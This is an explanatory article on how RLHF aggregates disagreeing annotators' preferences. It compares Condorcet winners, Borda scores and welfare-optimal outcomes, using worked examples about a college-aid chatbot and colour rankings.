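# Condorcet winners and welfare-optimal outcomes in aggregating annotator preferences

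## What is a Condorcet winner, and what is a welfare-optimal outcome?

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every alternative in a head-to-head majority vote. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who wrote about the paradoxes of majority voting in 1785. A welfare-optimal outcome is the option that does people the most good on average, which depends on how much each person would gain as well as which option they would pick. Both ideas belong to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

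The Condorcet winner is often also the welfare-optimal outcome, but the two can differ when a majority mildly prefers one option and a minority badly needs another. This old problem now arises in AI chatbots, whose behaviour companies shape by collecting judgements from many people who disagree. Training turns those judgements into a single pattern of behaviour, which settles the disagreement, often without anyone having decided how it should be settled.

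### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it at OpenAI to turn GPT-3, a model trained to continue text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. They hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. People who do this work are called annotators (some papers say raters or labelers), and together they form the annotator pool.

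Annotation starts with a prompt, such as a request for a short story in which a bear befriends a seal. The model writes two responses and an annotator says which is better. Sometimes annotators rank a longer list, and developers usually split the ranking into pairs. The record of each comparison contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one.

Developers then pool the records from all annotators and fit a reward model to them. A reward model is a second model that gives any response a single score, and fitting means adjusting it until its scores predict the recorded choices as well as they can. Ouyang and colleagues drew on about 33,000 prompts for this step. Finally, developers train the chatbot itself to write responses that score well. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, write this last step as a search for the model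 π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

average reward of π's responses − τ × KL(π, starting model)

The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities for its responses have moved from those of the starting model. The parameter τ sets how heavily this change is penalized. When τ is small, the new model can differ greatly from the starting model if that raises its score.

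The method works well by its own standard. Annotators preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to that of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

The records do not include who the annotator was, though. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for missing information like this, which affects the choice but never reaches the reward model. If wealthy and poor annotators choose differently, the reward model is fitted to conflicting labels with no record of who gave which. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field, note that the standard approach treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. That is reasonable for arithmetic but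 much less so for advice or politics, where two careful people can prefer different answers from the same pair.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure served the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labelers and researchers. People outside the annotator pool leave no records, which creates further difficulties when they have the most to lose.

### Counting heads

Take one prompt and a short list of candidate responses. The win rate of response x over response y is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator picks x when offered the two:

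P(x ≻ y) = average over annotators i of pᵢ(x ≻ y)

Here pᵢ(x ≻ y) is the chance that annotator i picks x over y. If annotators always pick the response that is better for them, each chance is 0 or 1, and the win rate is the share of annotators who favour x. Since an annotator has to pick one of the two, P(x ≻ y) and P(y ≻ x) add to 1.

A response x is a Condorcet winner if

P(x ≻ y) > 1/2 for every other response y.

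Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, give this definition and note that a set of responses can have at most one such winner. The reason is short: two winners would each have to beat the other, and their win rates against each other would then add up to more than 1. A Condorcet loser is the mirror image, a response x for which

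P(x ≻ y) < 1/2 for every other response y.

Neither a Condorcet winner nor a welfare-optimal outcome depends much on how many annotators rank a response first. Suppose 45% of annotators prefer a left-leaning answer, 45% a right-leaning one and 10% a neutral one, and both partisan groups rank the neutral answer second. The neutral answer beats each rival by 55 to 45, so it is the Condorcet winner, even though 90% of annotators prefer another answer. Conversely, a response that 40% of annotators rank first and 60% rank last is a Condorcet loser.

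There may also be no Condorcet winner. Pásztor and colleagues illustrate this with three types of annotator and three responses. Suppose each type makes up a third of the pool. The first type ranks the responses A, B, C from best to worst, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. The first and third types prefer A to B, so A beats B by two thirds to one third. B beats C and C beats A by the same margin, so no response beats both of the others.

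| Win rate of | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/3 | – | 2/3 |
| C | 2/3 | 1/3 | – |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Each annotator's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Whichever response a developer picks, two thirds of the annotators prefer the same alternative to it. The cycle doesn't require equal thirds. With these three rankings, it persists as long as each type makes up less than half of the pool. Once one type passes half, its favourite becomes the Condorcet winner.

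How often this happens depends on how people's rankings vary. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and Liu and colleagues estimated by simulation that about 6% of all the ways to divide a population among those six rankings produce a cycle. That figure treats every division as equally likely, so it does not estimate how often cycles occur among real annotators. A Condorcet winner can also exist alongside a cycle. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses beat each other in a cycle while a fourth, the Condorcet winner, beats all three, with win rates between 51% and 53%.

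The Borda score is another way to use the same win rates. It takes its name from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the voting rule behind it in the eighteenth century. Where the Condorcet test asks whether a response wins each contest, the Borda score averages the margins:

Borda(x) = average of P(x ≻ y) over the responses y that x meets in comparisons

A score of 0.7 means that x wins 70% of its comparisons against a typical opponent. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* gives the older form, in which a voter who ranks m options gives m − 1 points to the top one, m − 2 to the next, and so on down to zero. If x is compared with every other option equally often, dividing its average points by m − 1 gives the same average win rate. In the cycle above, all three responses score 1/2, so the Borda score cannot separate them either.

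With three or more responses, a response other than the Condorcet winner can have the highest Borda score. Suppose 60% of annotators rank A, B, C and the other 40% rank B, C, A. Then A beats both rivals by 60 to 40 and is the Condorcet winner, with a Borda score of 0.6. B loses to A but beats C unanimously, so its score is higher, at 0.7, the average of 0.4 and 1. The difference matters for RLHF because, under idealised conditions, fitted reward models rank responses by their Borda scores.

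With only two responses, the one with the win rate above one half is both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner.

### Counting benefits

Win rates treat an annotator who cares a great deal exactly like one who barely cares. To bring in the difference one needs utilities. Write uᵢ(x) for the utility of response x to person i, a number for how good that outcome is for them. The stake that person i has in the choice between x and y is the size of the gap:

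stakeᵢ(x, y) = |uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)|

Someone with a stake of zero can let a coin decide. Another word for stake is intensity, as in "intensity of preference". Welfare is the average utility over the affected population, meaning everyone whose wellbeing depends on how the system behaves:

W(x) = average over affected people i of uᵢ(x)

The welfare-optimal response is the one with the highest W. Unlike a Condorcet winner, it always exists when the list of responses is finite, though several responses may tie.

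In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) set utilities between 0 and 1 and take the same kind of average over users. Halpern and colleagues average over the population of annotators. These averages agree with welfare as defined above only if the users or annotators resemble the people affected.

Average utility also ignores how benefits are distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both have a welfare of 2. Several other measures account for this inequality, but average utility is the usual benchmark in this literature.

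Adding a constant to all of one person's utilities raises every W by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking of responses. Multiplying that person's utilities by ten, however, gives them ten times the influence. Welfare therefore requires a scale on which one person's gain can be compared with another's, and philosophers and economists have long disputed whether such a scale exists.

If we accept this scale, response x has higher welfare than response y when the average of uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y) across people is positive. If people choose without error, a majority chooses x when this difference is positive for more than half of them, regardless of its size.

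### The grant example

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented company that has built a chatbot to guide high school students through college admissions. The company asks its customers which responses they find helpful, including whether they would like to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Most customers come from high-income families, so most of the feedback favours other content, and RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. The majority gets a slightly more useful chatbot, but low-income students lose advice they rely on to work out how to afford college.

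Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that perhaps 80% of users in the scenario are high-income, but they don't specify utilities, so the ones in the table below are illustrative. Each low-income student gains 1 from seeing the aid information, and each high-income student gains 0.1 from seeing other content. Each group gains zero from the response meant for the other.

| Group | Share of users | Utility of aid information | Utility of other content |
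|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income students | 20% | 1 | 0 |
| High-income students | 80% | 0 | 0.1 |
| Welfare (average over all users) | 100% | 0.20 | 0.08 |

If everyone picks what is better for them, 80% vote against the aid information. Other content is the Condorcet winner, with a win rate of 0.8, and the aid information is the Condorcet loser. But the aid information yields welfare of 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, while other content yields only 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. In a group of 100 students, showing the other content gives 80 of them 0.1 units each, or 8 units in total, while the remaining 20 each miss out on a full unit.

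We cannot calculate the welfare values of 0.20 and 0.08 from the ballots alone, because a student who would gain 1 and a student who would gain 0.01 cast the same vote. If the low-income students gained only 0.01, the vote would still be 80 to 20, but the welfare of the aid information would drop to 0.002 and the majority's choice would have the higher welfare.

### When choices are noisy

In the example so far everyone chooses without error. Real annotators misread things, lose concentration, or care so little that they click almost at random. The usual way to allow for this is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of choosing a response rises with its utility advantage along an S-shaped curve:

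pᵢ(x ≻ y) = σ(β × [uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)]), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ is the logistic curve. It equals one half when the two utilities are equal and approaches 1 as the advantage of x grows. The number β is choice precision, or how reliably people pick what is better for them. At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β goes to infinity their chance of making a mistake goes to zero. Gölz and colleagues call β a temperature, while Halpern and colleagues write it as η and use β for something else.

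At β = 5, a person with a stake of 0.1 picks the better response about 62% of the time, and a person with a stake of 1 does so about 99% of the time. Noisy choices therefore carry some information about how much people care, but they understate the differences. The second person's stake is ten times the first's, yet the rate at which they pick the better response is only about four times as far from 50% (49 percentage points against 12).

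If a developer could put the same pair to the same person over and over, the frequencies would reveal that person's stake, given β. Gölz and colleagues make this point and then explain why it offers little help in practice: the comparisons carry no names, and a user may supply only one. What a developer can estimate from the pooled records is the win rate, which is now an average of many people's curves:

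P(x ≻ y) = average over annotators i of σ(β × [uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)])

RLHF uses the same curve a second time, for a different purpose. When developers fit the reward model, they treat all the pooled records as the choices of one person whose utilities are the rewards r, and look for the rewards that make those records most probable under

P(x ≻ y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)).

Gölz and colleagues describe the result as the utility function of a "mythical" user. In the grant example with error-free voters, other content has a win rate of 0.8, which the logistic curve reaches at a gap of about 1.39. The fitted reward model therefore scores other content about 1.39 points above the aid information, and would do so even if the low-income students had a hundred times as much at stake.

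## When does the majority's choice maximise welfare?

A reward model that doesn't account for stakes does no harm when the majority's choice also has the higher welfare. With two options, one inequality determines whether it does.

### The condition for two options

Suppose a share m of the affected people, more than half, are better off with option x and the rest are better off with option y. Let S be the mean stake on the majority side and s the mean stake on the minority side. If everyone votes for what is better for them, x wins the vote, and its advantage in welfare is

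W(x) − W(y) = m × S − (1 − m) × s.

The majority's choice is therefore best exactly when m × S exceeds (1 − m) × s, which we can rearrange as

s / S < m / (1 − m).

The right-hand side is the number of majority members per minority member. If four people outvote one, the losing option gives higher welfare only if the one person's stake is more than four times the average stake of the four.

| Split of the vote | Minority's mean stake must exceed the majority's by a factor of |
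|---|---|
| 51/49 | 1.04 |
| 60/40 | 1.5 |
| 80/20 | 4 |
| 95/5 | 19 |

In the grant example, the ratio of stakes is 10 and the threshold is 4, so the majority's choice gives lower welfare. With the same stakes, the content high-income students prefer would give higher welfare only if they made up more than 10/11 of users, about 91%.

Lopsided votes are thus fairly safe, while a 51/49 vote gives almost no information about welfare. The condition also depends on averages, so a few people with large stakes can change the result. If 80 of 100 students each gain 0.1 from the majority's option and 19 of the other 20 each lose 0.1, the last student would have to lose more than 6.1 to reverse the result.

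### Why majority rule often does well

The best-known welfare argument for majority rule assumes that everyone has equal stakes. Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, imagined a committee that will vote on many proposals its members cannot yet foresee, and asked how many members, k, should have to agree before a proposal passes. A member loses when the committee rejects a proposal the member supports or passes one the member opposes. Rae assumed that each member is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others, and looked for the k that makes losing least likely. The answer is a simple majority, and Taylor (1969) proved in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* that no other k does as well.

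For a committee of five, the chance that a given member gets their way is easy to work out:

| Votes needed to pass a proposal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a member gets their way | 53% | 63% | 69% | 63% | 53% |

Majority rule is the only rule that never leaves more than half of the members on the losing side of a vote. If all stakes are equal, the option that satisfies more members also produces higher welfare. In the condition above, s/S is then 1 and m/(1 − m) is always greater than 1.

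In a footnote, Rae set aside the "problem of intensity" as theoretically intractable and noted that his assumptions imply equally intense preferences on every issue. We therefore can't infer from the Rae–Taylor result what happens when some people care more than others.

The majority's choice can still maximise welfare when stakes are unequal. If the people who favour x have the same average stake as the people who favour y, then S = s and the welfare advantage of the majority's choice is (2m − 1) × S, which is positive for any majority. The majority's choice may fail to maximise welfare when people's stakes are related to the side they favour. Azrieli (2017), in *The price of 'one person, one vote'*, sets a similar condition in his analysis of uncertain stakes. A person's expected stake must not depend on which people favour which option, though different people's stakes may be positively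 correlated.

We can see the difference by keeping the stakes from the grant example (1 for the 20% of students with low incomes, 0.1 for everyone else) and changing only who prefers what.

| Low-income students who prefer aid information | High-income students who prefer it | Overall vote for it | Ratio of mean stakes, minority to majority | Threshold m/(1 − m) | Higher welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
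| 40% | 40% | 40% | 1 | 1.5 | Other content |
| 70% | 40% | 46% | 1.9 | 1.17 | Aid information |
| 100% | 0% | 20% | 10 | 4 | Aid information |

Stakes are as unequal in the first row as in the last, but in the first row both groups split the same way and the majority's choice maximises welfare. In the middle row, a moderate difference between the groups is enough to make the majority's choice suboptimal, because the vote is close and the threshold is low.

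In many decisions, what gives people a large stake also determines their side. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, give the example of cuts to public health spending, which may matter more to a sick person than to a healthy one. The sick are presumably also more likely to oppose the cuts. Schmitz and Tröger studied choices between two options by a group whose members do not know in advance which side they will be on or how much they will care. They considered only rules that treat members alike and under which nobody can ever gain by lying. Such rules cannot use reports of how much people care, because people would exaggerate, so the outcome can depend only on the number of people on each side.

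Within this class, majority rule is optimal if members' utilities are independent. It remains optimal if they are "affiliated", which roughly means that the more strongly one person favours an option, the more likely others are to favour it too. It can fail when people in the minority tend to have more at stake than those in the majority. The best rule may then be to toss a coin unless the majority is large enough. Suppose that in a group of five, whenever the vote is 3–2, the two have an average stake of 2 and the three an average stake of 1. The minority's stakes then total 4 and the majority's total 3, so following the majority lowers total welfare. The group does better by tossing a coin at 3–2 and following the majority at 4–1 or 5–0, provided that a lone dissenter's stake stays below four times the majority's average. It can't follow the minority at 3–2, because members would then have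 a reason to vote against what they want.

A similar problem arises when one of the options is the status quo. Rae discussed people, such as conservatives, who mind unwanted change more than unwanted stability. If opponents of a change lose twice as much from it as its supporters gain, the condition above implies that the change raises welfare only when more than two thirds vote for it. This is a welfare argument for requiring a supermajority, and it depends on opponents having more at stake than supporters.

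Even when how much people have at stake is unrelated to which option they favour, majority rule may be the best only among rules that give everyone an equal vote. If some people are known to have more at stake, giving their votes more weight can increase welfare. Azrieli shows that the welfare lost by requiring equal votes grows as stakes become more unequal, and is largest when each person is equally likely to favour either option. Fleurbaey and Lojkine (2025), in *Optimal enfranchisement*, consider who should be allowed to vote. They find it optimal to restrict the vote to those with the highest stakes when the probability of a pattern of opinions doesn't depend on who holds which opinion. But if people vote independently and lean towards one option, a larger electorate is more likely to reach the right decision.

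### More than two options

With three or more options there may be no Condorcet winner, and each pair of options has its own split and its own stakes. Pivato (2014), in *Condorcet Meets Bentham*, gives a condition that covers all the pairs at once. (Jeremy Bentham was the English philosopher who made total happiness the measure of right policy.)

Each person i has a utility difference uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(b) between options a and b. Option a gives higher welfare than b if the mean of these differences is positive, and a majority prefers a if their median is positive. Pivato calls a population "reasonable" if the mean and median have the same sign for every pair of options.

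In a reasonable population, majority votes rank every pair in the same order as welfare does. The welfare ranking cannot contain a cycle because it sorts the options by a single number, so the majority preferences cannot contain one either. The option with the highest welfare beats every other option in a majority vote, so it is the Condorcet winner.

A wide enough gap in welfare between two options guarantees that the majority's choice maximises welfare. The median of a list is never more than one standard deviation from its mean, so the two must have the same sign if the mean is further from zero than one standard deviation. The grant example is far from meeting this test. The difference between aid information and other content has a mean of 0.12, a standard deviation of 0.44 and a median of −0.1.

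Pivato then asks when a large population is likely to be reasonable. Suppose each person's utilities are an independent draw from the same probability distribution, which has finite variance. Suppose also that in this distribution the mean and median of every pairwise difference are nonzero and have the same sign. For any one pair, two accidents could still spoil the agreement in an actual group of n people:

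- **The vote could go the wrong way.** Each person has a chance p, below one half, of preferring the option with the lower expected welfare. For large n, the chance that such people end up in the majority is less than 2√n × qⁿ, where q = 2√(p(1 − p)). If p is 0.4, q is about 0.98. With 10,000 people, √n × qⁿ is then smaller than 1 in 10⁸⁵.
- **The average could come out wrong.** A few extreme draws could give the group's mean difference the opposite sign from the true mean. The chance of this is at most C/n, where C is the variance of the difference divided by the square of its mean, taken for the pair where this ratio is largest.

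Adding these risks over all pairs among K options gives

P(population is not reasonable) < (K²/2) × (2√n × qⁿ + C/n).

The bound shrinks to zero as n grows. For seven options, 10,000 people and C = 10, it is about 2.5%, so the Condorcet winner is the welfare-optimal option with a probability of at least 97.5%. C = 10 means that individual differences have a standard deviation about three times their mean. For 40 people, the number of contractors Ouyang and colleagues hired, the C/n term alone raises the bound above 6. A probability can't exceed 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a pool of that size.

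Any normal (bell-shaped) distribution qualifies if no two options have the same mean, because its mean and median coincide. Pivato proves a similar result for spatial models, which political scientists use to describe elections. In these models, each voter has an ideal point in a space of policies, such as tax rates and spending levels, and likes an option less the farther it lies from that point. If the ideal points are spread evenly enough around a centre, and utility falls at a constant or increasing rate with distance, the option closest to the centre is very likely to be both the Condorcet winner and the welfare optimum. If options tie in expected welfare, the Condorcet winner may miss the maximum but will still come close to it.

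The condition fails when a population is skewed enough that a few large differences put the mean and median on opposite sides of zero. This can happen even when people are drawn independently. For example, each student added to a population could independently have a 20% chance of having a low income. As the population grew, it would become more certain both that the majority prefers other content and that aid information has the higher welfare, because larger populations match the underlying distribution more closely.

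Pivato is more concerned about independence itself, because members of the same community often have similar preferences. He argues that his results still hold if the correlations are weak enough for the group's means and medians to converge to those of the underlying distribution. He thinks it is an empirical question whether real populations satisfy his assumptions, and that the answer varies with the society and the policy. He proposes surveying a representative sample, for example about willingness to pay, and using a Condorcet method only if the sample satisfies them. This is sensible, but it requires the information about preference intensity that majority voting was supposed to make unnecessary.

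### Simulated elections

Another line of research builds artificial electorates with known utilities and checks how much welfare each voting method delivers. It began with Weber (1978), in *Comparison of Public Choice Systems*, who worked with formulas. In his "random society", each voter's utility for each candidate is an independent draw from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Weber measured a method by its effectiveness:

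effectiveness = (welfare of the elected candidate − welfare of a random candidate) / (welfare of the best candidate − welfare of a random candidate)

Each term is an expected value over many elections with a very large electorate. Later authors call this kind of measure social utility efficiency. A method scores 100% if it always elects the best candidate and 0% if it picks at random. These are some of Weber's results, as transcribed in endolith's *Some quotes from Weber (1978)*. Under plurality voting, each voter names one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins.

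| Candidates | Plurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.65% | 81.65% |
| 3 | 75.00% | 86.60% |
| 5 | 64.55% | 91.29% |
| 10 | 49.79% | 95.35% |

Majority rule between two candidates gets only 82% here, even though Pivato's theorem predicts near-perfect agreement in large populations, because Weber's candidates are equally good on average and only chance separates them. With 10,000 voters, a random candidate has an expected total utility of 5,000, the majority's choice about 5,013 and the better of the two candidates about 5,016. Majority rule therefore loses 18% of the possible gain, which is only about 16 units of utility.

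*A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems* (Merrill, 1984) compares seven voting methods by simulation, in random societies and in spatial models. Accurate Democracy's *Comparison of Voting Systems* reproduces results for five candidates from Merrill's later book. The spatial simulations draw voters' positions on two or four issues from a bell-shaped distribution. Black's method elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise.

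| Social utility efficiency (%) | Plurality | Borda | Black (Condorcet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random society | 70 | 95 | 93 |
| Spatial model, candidates as spread out as voters | 64 to 93 | 98 to 99 | 97 to 99 |
| Spatial model, candidates half as spread out | −1 to 52 | 96 to 99 | 96 to 98 |

Plurality can do worse than a random pick because moderate candidates split the centrist vote, which lets an extreme candidate win. Borda and Condorcet methods both do very well, with Borda slightly ahead.

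A Condorcet winner can score highly without being the welfare optimum. Among elections with a Condorcet winner, a different candidate had the highest welfare in 22% of cases in the random society and 10 to 20% in the spatial models. Merrill concluded that the two criteria are quite different, but that the Condorcet winner generally has high welfare. When it isn't the candidate with the highest welfare, it tends to be a close second.

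The assumptions behind these simulated electorates favour majority rule. In Weber's random society, every voter's utilities come from the same distribution, so people who prefer one candidate have the same expected stake as people who prefer another. Merrill also rescaled each voter's utilities before adding them up. With two candidates, this gives every voter an equal stake, so majority rule always maximises the rescaled total. In a spatial model where utility falls in proportion to distance, the distance between two candidates limits any voter's stake in the choice between them, and a symmetrical distribution of voters has people with large stakes on both sides. None of these simulations contains a group like the low-income students, who share both a preference and a reason to care ten times as much.

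Real opinions provide a somewhat harder test. *The relative efficiency of approval and Condorcet voting procedures* (Merrill and Tideman, 1991) used utilities from American presidential election surveys between 1972 and 1984, in which respondents rated candidates on a "feeling thermometer". A Condorcet method and approval voting, where voters may support as many candidates as they like, chose candidates with very similar average utility, and plurality did significantly worse. However, the thermometer runs from 0 to 100 for everyone, so a respondent whose livelihood depends on the result can give no higher rating than one who merely likes the candidate. The surveys could therefore easily miss the differences in stakes that would make a majority's choice bad for overall welfare.

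## Which outcome do preference-trained models end up with?

Weber and Merrill knew which voting rule they were testing, but chatbot developers usually don't choose one. Fitting a reward model still amounts to using a voting rule. In the idealised case it is the Borda rule, but small changes in procedure can turn it into a different rule with a different winner.

### Why a fitted reward follows the Borda score

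Take one prompt and a finite list of responses. For each comparison, the developer draws two responses independently from the same distribution and asks a random annotator to choose. Suppose the developer collects so many comparisons that every win rate is known exactly, and that each response can take any score, whatever the others get. Finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable then means minimising

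L(r) = − average over drawn pairs (x, y) of P(x ≻ y) × log σ(r(x) − r(y)).

At the minimum, a tiny change to any one score leaves L unchanged. The derivative of L with respect to r(x) is the probability of drawing x multiplied by

average over y of [σ(r(x) − r(y)) − P(x ≻ y)].

This average must therefore be zero for every response that the developer ever draws. The average of P(x ≻ y) over y is the Borda score of x (counting a response drawn against itself as a tie), so

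Borda(x) = average over y of σ(r(x) − r(y)).

In other words, the fitted reward gets the average win rate of each response right, even if it gets individual contests wrong.

Define f(t) as the average over y of σ(t − r(y)). Each term rises with t, so f does too. By the equation above, Borda(x) = f(r(x)) for every response x. One response therefore has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward, which completes the proof.

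The proof assumes that the minimum occurs at finite scores. This fails if, for example, everyone prefers x to everything else, because raising r(x) then always improves the fit. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid this by adding a small penalty on the squared scores. If the developer draws pairs uniformly, the equation becomes Borda(x) = f(r(x)) + c × r(x) for some positive constant c. The right-hand side still rises with r(x), so r and Borda still give the same ranking.

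This version of the proof comes from Halpern and colleagues, who trace the equation to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Ford did in 1957. All of them assumed that the win rates came from a Bradley–Terry model. Anderson and colleagues stated the result in its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF, where the win rates average over annotators with different preferences. They also credit Rajkumar and Agarwal with similar results from 2014.

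### Red, blue and green

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which the Borda winner is not the Condorcet winner. Five people rank three colours. Two of them rank red, green, blue, and the other three rank blue, red, green.

Red gets two votes against blue and five against green, for a total of 7. Blue gets three against each rival, for a total of 6, and green's total is 2. Red therefore has the highest Borda score, and a fully optimised RLHF model would answer "red". But blue is the Condorcet winner because it beats both rivals by three votes to two, and it is also the first choice of a majority.

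If we fit the reward to these votes, setting green's score to 0, red scores about 1.55 and blue about 1.24. These scores imply the following win rates:

| Contest | Actual win rate | Win rate implied by the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

The fit is off by about 18 percentage points in every contest, and each colour's two errors cancel out. It gets the red–blue contest backwards, which offsets its errors in the contests with green. The majorities are consistent (blue over red over green), so a score that matches all of them exists, but Bradley–Terry fitting doesn't find it.

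As in the grant example, the ballots don't determine which option has higher welfare. Suppose the first two people value red at 1, green at 0.5 and blue at 0, while the other three value blue at 1 and green at 0. Green then can't have the highest welfare.

| Value of red to the three who prefer blue | Total utility of red | Total utility of blue | Higher welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 3 | Red |
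| 0.1 | 2.3 | 3 | Blue |

The ballots are the same in both rows, so a method that uses only rankings must give the same answer in both and will be wrong in one. The break-even value is 1/3, where each of the two people who prefer red has 1.5 times as much at stake as each of the three who prefer blue, which is the threshold for a 60/40 vote.

Using Borda scores to infer how strongly people prefer one option to another would be a guess based on which other options happen to be on the list. A person who ranks green between red and blue may see a wider gap between red and blue, but removing green changes the winner even though nobody has changed their mind about those two. Without green, blue beats red by three to two and RLHF picks blue.

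The grant example has only two responses, so Borda agrees with the majority and picks other content. Suppose we add four responses that every high-income student ranks below both originals and every low-income student ranks between the aid information and the other content. The aid information then wins an average of 4.2 of its 5 comparisons, against 4.0 for other content, so Borda picks the aid information. It would do this even if the low-income students had almost nothing at stake.

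Merely rewording responses can also change the result. Suppose the list contains three wordings of "blue", two of "red" and one of "green", and that annotators choose at random between wordings of the same answer. Each "blue" now has a Borda score of 0.55 and each "red" about 0.53, so blue wins. In general, red wins only if "green" makes up more than a fifth of the responses drawn. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models routinely produce near-duplicates, so the winner can depend on how often the model happened to phrase an answer a certain way. They describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, though the developer must still decide what counts as close.

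The top-ranked outcome also depends on which pairs annotators compare. In the cycle that Pásztor and colleagues describe (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), the fitted reward ranks A first if the data have no comparisons between A and C, B first if they have none between A and B, and C first if they have none between B and C.

### From scores to behaviour

When the developer trains the chatbot on these scores, with the penalty τ for moving away from the starting model, the best possible result is

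π(x) ∝ π₀(x) × exp(r(x) / τ),

where π₀(x) is the probability that the starting model gives response x. Training therefore raises the probability of responses with high Borda scores relative to those with low ones. Suppose the starting model names each colour a third of the time. With τ = 1, the trained model answers "red" 51% of the time, "blue" 38% and "green" 11%. With τ = 0.1, it answers "red" 95% of the time and almost never "green". A modest difference in fitted scores can thus become a large difference in behaviour.

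Liu and colleagues note that τ is typically small in practice, and a small τ favours the response with the highest score. A larger τ preserves more of the minority's answer, but only to the extent that the starting model already gave it. As Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue, the penalty produces a compromise between the Borda winner and the tendencies of a pretrained model, which nobody chose to match human preferences.

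### Majority labels and single labels

Some developers ask several annotators to compare the same pair and keep only the majority's answer. This turns every win rate above one half into 1 and every win rate below it into 0. With these new win rates, the Borda score in the Borda theorem becomes the share of rivals that a response beats by a majority. Ranking responses by this share is known as Copeland's rule. A Condorcet winner comes first because it beats every rival, while every other response loses to at least one.

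Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove this and recommend majority labels for that reason. In the colour example, blue wins two contests, red one and green none, so the reward model now prefers blue. That raises welfare if red is worth 0.1 to the majority and lowers it if red is worth 0.9. In the grant example, majority labels remove the low-income students' preferences from the data entirely, because an 80/20 vote is recorded as unanimous.

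Xiao and colleagues also argue that ordinary RLHF often finds the Condorcet winner without any such step. They assume that only one annotator labels each pair of responses, though different annotators may label different pairs. Every recorded win rate is then 0 or 1, so the same reasoning applies. They consider this assumption realistic because a second label for every pair would double the cost of annotation. However, Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects do take majority votes.

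Under this assumption, RLHF selects the Condorcet winner of the recorded labels, which may differ from that of the population. Suppose a different random annotator labels each of the three pairs of colours. Blue beats red with probability 0.6 and green with probability 0.6, so it wins both contests 36% of the time. Red beats blue with probability 0.4 and always beats green, so it wins both 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three colours get the same score. Red, the Borda winner, is therefore more likely to win than blue, the population's Condorcet winner. If one annotator labels all three pairs, blue wins 60% of the time, but the result then reflects only that annotator's preferences.

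Xiao and colleagues describe the agreement with Condorcet as largely a side effect of saving money on labels. This agreement also requires a label for every pair on the list.

### Training without a reward score

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced, does away with the single score. The developer trains a preference model that takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that an annotator would prefer one to the other. Two chatbots then play a game: each writes a response to the same prompt, and each is trained to make its own response the preferred one. In practice, a model usually plays against versions of itself. The training aims for the policy π with the best result against its toughest opponent:

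maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that an annotator prefers a response from π to one from π′. Developers add penalties for moving away from the starting model, as in RLHF.

Without those penalties, and for a fixed list of responses, the solution is a maximal lottery. To define one, take the majority margin

M(x, y) = P(x ≻ y) − P(y ≻ x),

which is 0.2 for blue against red. A maximal lottery is a random choice among responses whose average margin against any other random choice is at least zero. If there is a Condorcet winner, always giving that response has a positive margin against everything else, so it is the only maximal lottery. Without ties, Liu and colleagues prove the converse as well: if there is no Condorcet winner, no single response solves the game. NLHF therefore answers "blue" every time in the colour example, and gives other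 content every time in the grant example.

When there is no Condorcet winner, the model has to mix responses. In the cycle with three equal groups, it gives each response a third of the time. With unequal groups, the proportions can differ greatly from the group sizes. Suppose 45% of annotators rank A, B, C, 30% rank B, C, A, and 25% rank C, A, B. A beats B by a margin of 0.4, B beats C by 0.5, and C beats A by 0.1. The probability of each response in the maximal lottery is proportional to the margin between the other two, which gives 50% for A, 10% for B and 40% for C. C appears four times as often as B, even though fewer annotators rank it first.

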